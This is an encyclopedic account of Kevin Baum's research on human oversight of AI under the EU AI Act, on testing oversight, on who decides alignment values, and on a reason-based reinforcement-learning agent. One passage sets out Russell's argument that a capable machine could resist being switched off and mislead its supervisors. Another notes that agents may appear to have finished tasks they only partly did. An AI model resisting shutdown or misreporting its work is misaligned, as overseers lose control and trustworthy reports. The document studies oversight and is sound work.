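Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Its fourth paragraph lists five things that supervisors must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Sterz and colleagues compared this list with their own conditions, using the corrected version of the text that the European Parliament approved in March 2024.

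| What the supervisor must be able to do | Matching conditions |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it | Epistemic access |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Epistemic access, self-control |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Causal power, self-control |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Causal power, self-control |

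Fitting intentions have no direct counterpart, because the Act regulates what people do and largely leaves aside their reasons, although its heavy penalties give them a motive to comply. Sterz and colleagues call the list a loose collection. It is very specific about a stop button but vague about understanding a system's limits. It includes automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking, but not exhaustion or other biases. It also omits the system's input. If someone has entered an applicant's grades on the wrong scale, a supervisor may interpret the output correctly and still miss the mistake.

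Technical standards will fill in some of the detail. But complying with them only creates a presumption that a provider has met the law's requirements, so courts will have to decide what "effectively" means. Sterz and colleagues offer their four conditions as a definition.

Ben Green, who analysed 41 policy documents on oversight, doubts that people can meet the conditions. He thinks institutions should have to show that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so. Companies also often buy such software because experts make mistakes, and then ask the same experts to catch the software's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that people have caught errors in some cases. They add that a productive debate needs a clear idea of what effective oversight is. This is a good reason to define it, but it doesn't show that oversight works. They also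 leave open how much knowledge or control is enough in a given case, which a court would often have to decide.

Other researchers have since taken up the conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds advice for interface designers, drawn from the psychology of work. Designers may be unable to keep people with bad intentions out of the job, but they can make it more motivating for everyone else. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, make epistemic access harder. According to Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), agents can go wrong in turning a goal into a plan or in carrying out the plan, and may seem to have succeeded when they have done only part of the task.

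### Governance, trust and superintelligence

In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. On 18 May Baum, Bryson and colleagues replied in *From fear to action* (2023) that the world needed governance instead of a pause. Baum comes first among the thirteen authors because the list is alphabetical. Virginia Dignum coordinated the writing.

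They argued that a pause alone would not make AI beneficial, and that the models already in use would keep affecting society. They said the EU and other international bodies were already working on rules, and that safety was too important to leave to AI laboratories. In their view, the biggest risk was that people would develop or use relatively weak systems irresponsibly. They also worried about the power of a few private companies and asked whether there should be publicly owned language models. They welcomed rational debate about more general AI in the long term, but thought speculation about losing control of civilisation distracted from present problems.

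Baum expressed a similar view in his interview with Barbara Steffen at the AISoLA conference in October 2023. He revised the interview text later, since it mentions his post at CERTAIN and cites papers from 2024. Steffen asked him to place the future of AI on a scale from 1, for systems like ChatGPT, to 10, for general AI that surpasses human capabilities. He found the scale too simple but chose 7 or 8. He expected combinations of specialised systems to solve problems that had seemed insurmountable, and thought such combinations might count as general AI. He did not expect a single superintelligent system, or machines with human-like consciousness in the foreseeable future.

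He was more afraid that a few corporations would gain the power to manipulate public opinion and weaken democracy, and that states would misuse the technology. He said ethical guidelines and goodwill were not enough, and called for "hard regulation" and an organisation that would continually check whether the laws still fitted the technology. He also wanted a non-profit infrastructure to support AI for purposes such as education and city transport beyond the usual funding cycles.

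Baum departed from the text he had signed in May, in which the thirteen signatories wrote that AI systems are products and not something people can really trust. In the interview, which lists him and Steffen as authors, he defines trust as a willingness to take a risk because one expects good behaviour. He admits that AI cannot be trustworthy in the way a person can, but thinks people can trust it much as they trust an organisation or institution.

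Baum thinks that trust in a system also depends on its certificates and on the institutions behind them, which have people who can answer for their decisions. This partly answers a possible objection that software, unlike a court or a bank, does not consist of people who can answer for it.

His relative lack of concern about superintelligence is harder to defend. The case for concern does not depend on machines being conscious or malicious. Russell argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. A machine more capable than the people supervising it may succeed. In the terms of the 2024 paper, it could take away their causal power and, by misleading them, their epistemic access. A society can in principle break up a company or repeal a bad law, but it might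 not be able to regain control of such a machine.

Baum and his co-authors could answer that governance helps against both dangers, and that current harms were certain while superintelligence was hypothetical. But a pause can itself be part of governance, and serious present harms do not make later ones unlikely. The two fears also overlap, because a company that controlled the most capable systems would have the kind of power that worried Baum. By spring 2024 he had returned to research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values or intentions.

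## Present posts and research on oversight and alignment, 2025–2026

In December 2026 Baum has posts in Saarbrücken, Hamburg and Oxford. DFKI is still his main employer, and he leads the RAIME group there, as the Oxford Internet Institute confirms in its profile of him. His DFKI staff page, *Dr. phil. Kevin Baum, M.A. M.Sc*, lists him in Verena Wolf's department, NMM, but not as deputy head. When he took over CERTAIN in December 2023, DFKI announced that he would also remain Wolf's deputy, and he still uses that title on an undated Saarland University page. His Hamburg and Oxford profiles also omit it, so he may well have given it up.

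Sources disagree about Baum's title at CERTAIN, but "member of the executive board" is the best supported. CERTAIN itself used it in May 2026, and the Oxford profile, which dates from June 2026 or later, gives the same title. His author profile at In-Mind, an online psychology magazine, still lists him as head of the centre, and the Institute for Ethics in Technology writes that he "co-heads" it. He was still head in spring 2024. The change probably came by mid-2025, since CERTAIN's *Executive Board Member Kevin Baum co-publishes research paper on Human Oversight* is about a paper for a conference in spring 2025.

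Baum is a senior researcher at the Institute for Ethics in Technology at Hamburg University of Technology. His PhilPeople profile lists the post as part-time. The institute's head is Maximilian Kiener, a philosopher who works on consent and responsibility. The title of Kiener's 2025 article "AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance" seems to contradict Baum's 2022 paper on Herbert and April. Baum has also been a research associate in Oxford since June 2026, working with Johann Laux on how to put Article 14 of the EU AI Act into practice.

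His DFKI page also lists SAgA, short for "Safe-by-Design Agentic AI", a project that Germany's federal research ministry is funding from October 2026 to September 2029. Building safety into AI agents from the start matters because they may act faster than anyone can check.

### In the loop, on the loop, and oversight

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that computer scientists use the phrase "human in the loop" both for someone who labels training examples and for a manager who can override a hiring recommendation. They propose sorting such roles by what would happen if the person did nothing.

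A person is in the loop if there would be no output without her. For example, a judge may see software's estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend, but there is no parole decision without the judge. A person is on the loop if the system would carry on by itself but she could still stop or change it, like an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. Baum and Laux compare the judge's role to a gate and the operator's to a switch.

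Human oversight requires a person on the loop who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so that she substantially reduces the risks. The warehouse operator would meet this definition if her employer trained her to recognise dangerous behaviour and gave her the time and authority to stop the robots.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and lawyers widely read it as requiring a person in the decision chain. Someone who approves every file without reading it could meet that requirement without overseeing anything. Baum and Laux think that good supervision from outside the chain, as Article 14 of the AI Act demands, may protect people better.

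Article 14 has an awkward rule for software that identifies people remotely from biometric data. The authority using it may generally act on a match only after at least two people have separately confirmed it. The Act treats this rule as part of human oversight, even though the two people's confirmation is a required step before the authority acts. Baum and Laux could answer that their role depends on which process is meant. The two people are on the loop for the match, which the software produces without them, but in the loop for the arrest, which can't follow without them. The paper allows for such cases and doesn't aim to interpret the Act's terms. Anyone applying it to the Act will still have to decide which process counts.

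Baum and Laux also distinguish three times at which a person on the loop can act. She can intervene before an output takes effect, review the logs later and correct the system's future behaviour, or set limits in advance. A driver can't correct an emergency braking manoeuvre while it happens, but someone can adjust beforehand how sensitive the brakes are. Setting limits in advance counts as involvement rather than ordinary design only if people can watch how the system behaves and revise the limits. Baum and Laux expect that AI agents may be too fast and opaque for people to correct one action at a time, and are developing this "anticipatory" form of oversight further.

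A supervisor in the right position can still lack independent judgement. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a clinician supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, she has learned to assess danger the way the system does, even when she overrides it. She may therefore miss the same patients it does. Baum and Laux suggest having someone else review the overall pattern of decisions, or designing software that shows operators where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

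In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), other researchers apply the distinction to people who supervise AI agents in less critical tasks. The researchers expect this job to become more common.

### Testing whether oversight works

If the law requires effective oversight, somebody has to check whether companies provide it. GovTech Campus Deutschland brought together about 50 experts from federal organisations, universities and civil society to work on oversight under Laux's guidance. Their first result was a short paper, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025). Markus Langer is the psychologist from EIS, and Veronika Lazar works at the Federal Office for Information Security.

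The three compare two ways of testing. With a checklist, an auditor records whether the supervisor has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but she may know about automation bias and still rely too much on the software. The list could also grow indefinitely, for example with the skills she needs or the longest shift she may work.

The alternative is an experiment in which supervisors monitor the system for a set time. Researchers record whether the supervisors notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. They can also compare designs, such as different kinds of explanation, to see which helps most. This produces evidence about oversight itself, but it takes time and people trained in such studies. The results may not transfer to another workplace, and it is unclear how often a company should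 repeat the test after software updates or staff changes.

Rare mistakes also make it difficult in practice to test a supervisor. If lending software makes one serious error in a thousand decisions, a supervisor who checks a thousand real files will encounter about one, which is too few to judge how well she catches errors. Researchers can insert extra errors, but she may then become more alert than she would be during normal work.

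Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt. But a company with perfect paperwork and inattentive supervisors would pass the checklist without raising doubt. Running experiments at some randomly selected companies as well would be safer.

Fairness is harder still, because it has several definitions and no system can satisfy them all. If researchers disagree about which outputs were unfair, they can't say which ones the supervisor should have rejected. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and that small businesses might avoid AI because they can't tell whether they are following the law. According to CERTAIN, Jeanne Dillschneider of the law firm reuschlaw asked for quick checks of risk class and compliance instead of a weaker AI Act when she visited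 Baum and his colleagues. Such checks would help a small firm find out which rules apply to it, but they have the same weakness as checklists.

### Who decides what AI is aligned to

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) describe the normative problem of alignment as deciding in advance what limits an AI system should have. The technical problem is to make the system keep to those limits. They examine whether the normative problem should be settled by moral experts (what they call the epistocratic approach) or democratically by the people affected.

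They think researchers often confuse the two problems. Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or on a written list of principles, as in constitutional AI. Neither method determines who should decide. Although using ratings may sound democratic and using principles elitist, experts could supply the ratings and the public could write the principles.

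The case for involving the people affected begins with disagreement. Reasonable people differ about which considerations matter and how much, and philosophers dispute whether moral questions have correct answers. Nobody can therefore justify a contested rule simply by proving it right, but the rule may still be legitimate if everyone affected has a say in it.

Democratic decisions might also be better, because people may know their own interests best and a large group may be more reliable than its members. Condorcet's jury theorem makes the second reason precise. If voters judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote among three is right about 65 per cent of the time, and among 101 about 98 per cent. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, a majority vote among 101 is almost always wrong. But real voters influence one another, and moral experts could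 also vote among themselves. The theorem assumes that there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the doubt that motivated the democratic approach.

Steingrüber and Baum find an argument from coercion more promising. Suppose a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers consider that wrong. If nearly all shopping goes through this assistant, they are imposing their values on everyone who uses it. To turn this into a case for democracy, its supporters have to show that

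- the designers really coerce users,
- the coercion is unjustified,
- a democratic procedure would justify it, and
- experts could not prevent or justify it in some other way.

None of these steps is easy. A user who can switch to another assistant or walk to the butcher is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket. A democratic procedure also needs rules, such as equal votes, which some of those affected may reject. People might also agree on so little that their rules would hardly restrain an AI. Experts could use a method designed for moral uncertainty, such as weighting each moral theory by its plausibility and choosing the option with the highest weighted value. They could also support competition so that no single assistant becomes unavoidable.

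Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough by itself. For at least some uses, they favour combining expert judgement with public participation and safeguards against AI monopolies. They do not settle who should make which decisions.

Competition protects users better than it protects other people. In a market with ten hiring systems, an employer can choose which one to use, but April, the applicant in Baum's 2022 paper, has no say in which one ranks her. The democratic approach is supposed to include everyone affected, and April's lack of choice seems a stronger reason for that approach than the inconvenience of a user who wants meat.

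Even a fair vote may not settle the matter for long, because values change and AI systems can themselves change them, as Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. If people come to want what their assistants have encouraged, asking them again what they want is a poor check on the assistants. Großmann, who also works at DFKI, cites a 2025 paper by Baum and Marija Slavkovik for the related point that adding up people's preferences can move the moral choices elsewhere without removing them.

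### An agent that acts on reasons

Once people have chosen the rules, a machine still needs a way to act when two of them conflict. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for reinforcement learning agents to handle such conflicts. Its example is a small grid world in which an agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People move around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in.

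An agent that earns rewards only for fast deliveries has no reason to care about any of this. Other researchers add a reward for moral behaviour, but then they have to put a number on how good each act is, and the agent can't give a moral justification for what it did. Baum and colleagues use the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons instead. Its "default rules" connect a fact with an obligation that holds unless a stronger one defeats it. The bridge needs two:

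δ₁: someone is on the bridge → wait

δ₂: someone is drowning → rescue them

The agent starts without any rules and learns them from feedback. Once it has some, it works as follows.

1. It notes the morally relevant facts and finds the rules that apply to them.
2. It checks whether any next move is compatible with all of these rules. If someone on the bridge blocks the way to a drowning person, no move is.
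3. It drops a rule that conflicts with a higher-ranking one. If neither ranks higher, it chooses between them at random.
4. It blocks every move that doesn't fit the remaining obligations. Baum and colleagues call this filter a moral shield. The agent then chooses among the moves that are left.
5. If it acts wrongly, a "moral judge", which can be a person or a program, tells it what it should have done and why. The agent adds that rule if it is missing and ranks it above the rules it had followed.

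The set of permitted moves is

S = ⋂ T(δ), for all rules δ that remain after step 3,

where T(δ) contains every move that could begin to fulfil the obligation in δ. Suppose both δ₁ and δ₂ apply, the agent has no ranking yet, and it happens to choose δ₁. It may then move left, right or up, pull someone out or stand still, but it may not go down onto the bridge. The judge objects that it should have rescued the person because she was drowning. From then on δ₂ ranks above δ₁, and in the same situation the agent goes down.

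The agent's acts are justified by the reasons it has, but those reasons may be bad if the judge teaches it badly. Baum and colleagues had not yet tested the method in 2024.

Lisa Dargasz integrated reason-based moral decision-making into reinforcement learning in her master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). Baum and Felix Jahn advised her, Baum and Wolf reviewed the thesis, and she thanks her colleagues at RAIME. She trained separate neural networks to deliver packages, to rescue people and to predict when a move would push someone off a bridge. A program acted as judge and taught the agent to put rescuing first.

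She compared this agent with one that learned from a single combined reward, using a method by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. Each row below covers 1,000 runs, and the agents delivered the package in all of them. In the last two rows, every run began with one person drowning and another blocking the bridge, and a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person on the bridge into the water.

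| Agent and test | Runs with someone in the water | Rescues | People pushed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-based, original map | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Combined reward, original map | 874 | 874 | 0 |
| Reason-based, 10% risk of drowning per step | 1,000 | 761 | 456 |
| Reason-based, 30% risk of drowning per step | 1,000 | 413 | 450 |

On the original map, the reason-based agent did what the judge had taught it. It pushed people only when its two obligations conflicted, which happened 44 times. The other agent behaved better because it had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. It had also learned where a walker would fall in and waited there.

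That knowledge became useless when Dargasz moved the dangerous spot in a similar world with two bridges. The agent with the combined reward made 61 rescues in 791 runs with someone in the water. The reason-based agent also did poorly, with 99 in 396, but Dargasz only had to retrain its rescue network. For the other agent, she had to recalculate how much moral behaviour should count and retrain the whole agent. On a larger map, this calculation exceeded her two-hour limit, while the reason-based agent still made 568 rescues in 577 runs.

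The tests therefore show that a reason-based agent is easier to inspect and repair, but not that it behaves better. In the last row of the table, it pushed more people into the water than it rescued. Dargasz defends the ranking because the judge didn't know how likely anyone was to drown, but concedes that such results may make people resent it. If the judge does know, a fixed ranking is hard to defend. Baum's 2018 framework for the hospital robot let the strength of an argument depend on probability, and Dargasz suggests ranking reasons by expected outcomes in future work.

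Correct reasoning also didn't guarantee the expected behaviour. Under the judge's rule, the agent should have rescued whoever had fallen in first. But the rescue network earned its reward for getting everyone out of the water quickly, so it went to the nearest person, who was sometimes someone the agent had just pushed in.

### Public appearances

On 27 May 2026 Baum joined a discussion at the Saarland press club called "AI and Journalism: Between Tool, Weapon and Competitor". According to CERTAIN, it dealt with how AI affects the quality of information, the formation of opinions and trust in the media. Two days later CERTAIN, Algoright (the think tank Baum co-founded) and the state's centre for political education held a public evening in Saarbrücken on AI and authoritarianism. Topics included state surveillance, the manipulation of public opinion and the suppression of opposition. In the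 AISoLA interview, Baum had named manipulation by companies and misuse by states among his main fears.

He is also a member of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. At its 2026 conference, researchers from DFKI and CERTAIN presented work on safe AI and organised a workshop to encourage collaboration between disciplines, according to DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference*. On CERTAIN's website, Baum asks how ethics and practical reasoning can help keep AI aligned with human values and under effective oversight, even when people are uncertain about both morality and the facts. His Oxford profile now lists AI safety among his research interests, but it does not revise his interview comments on superintelligence.
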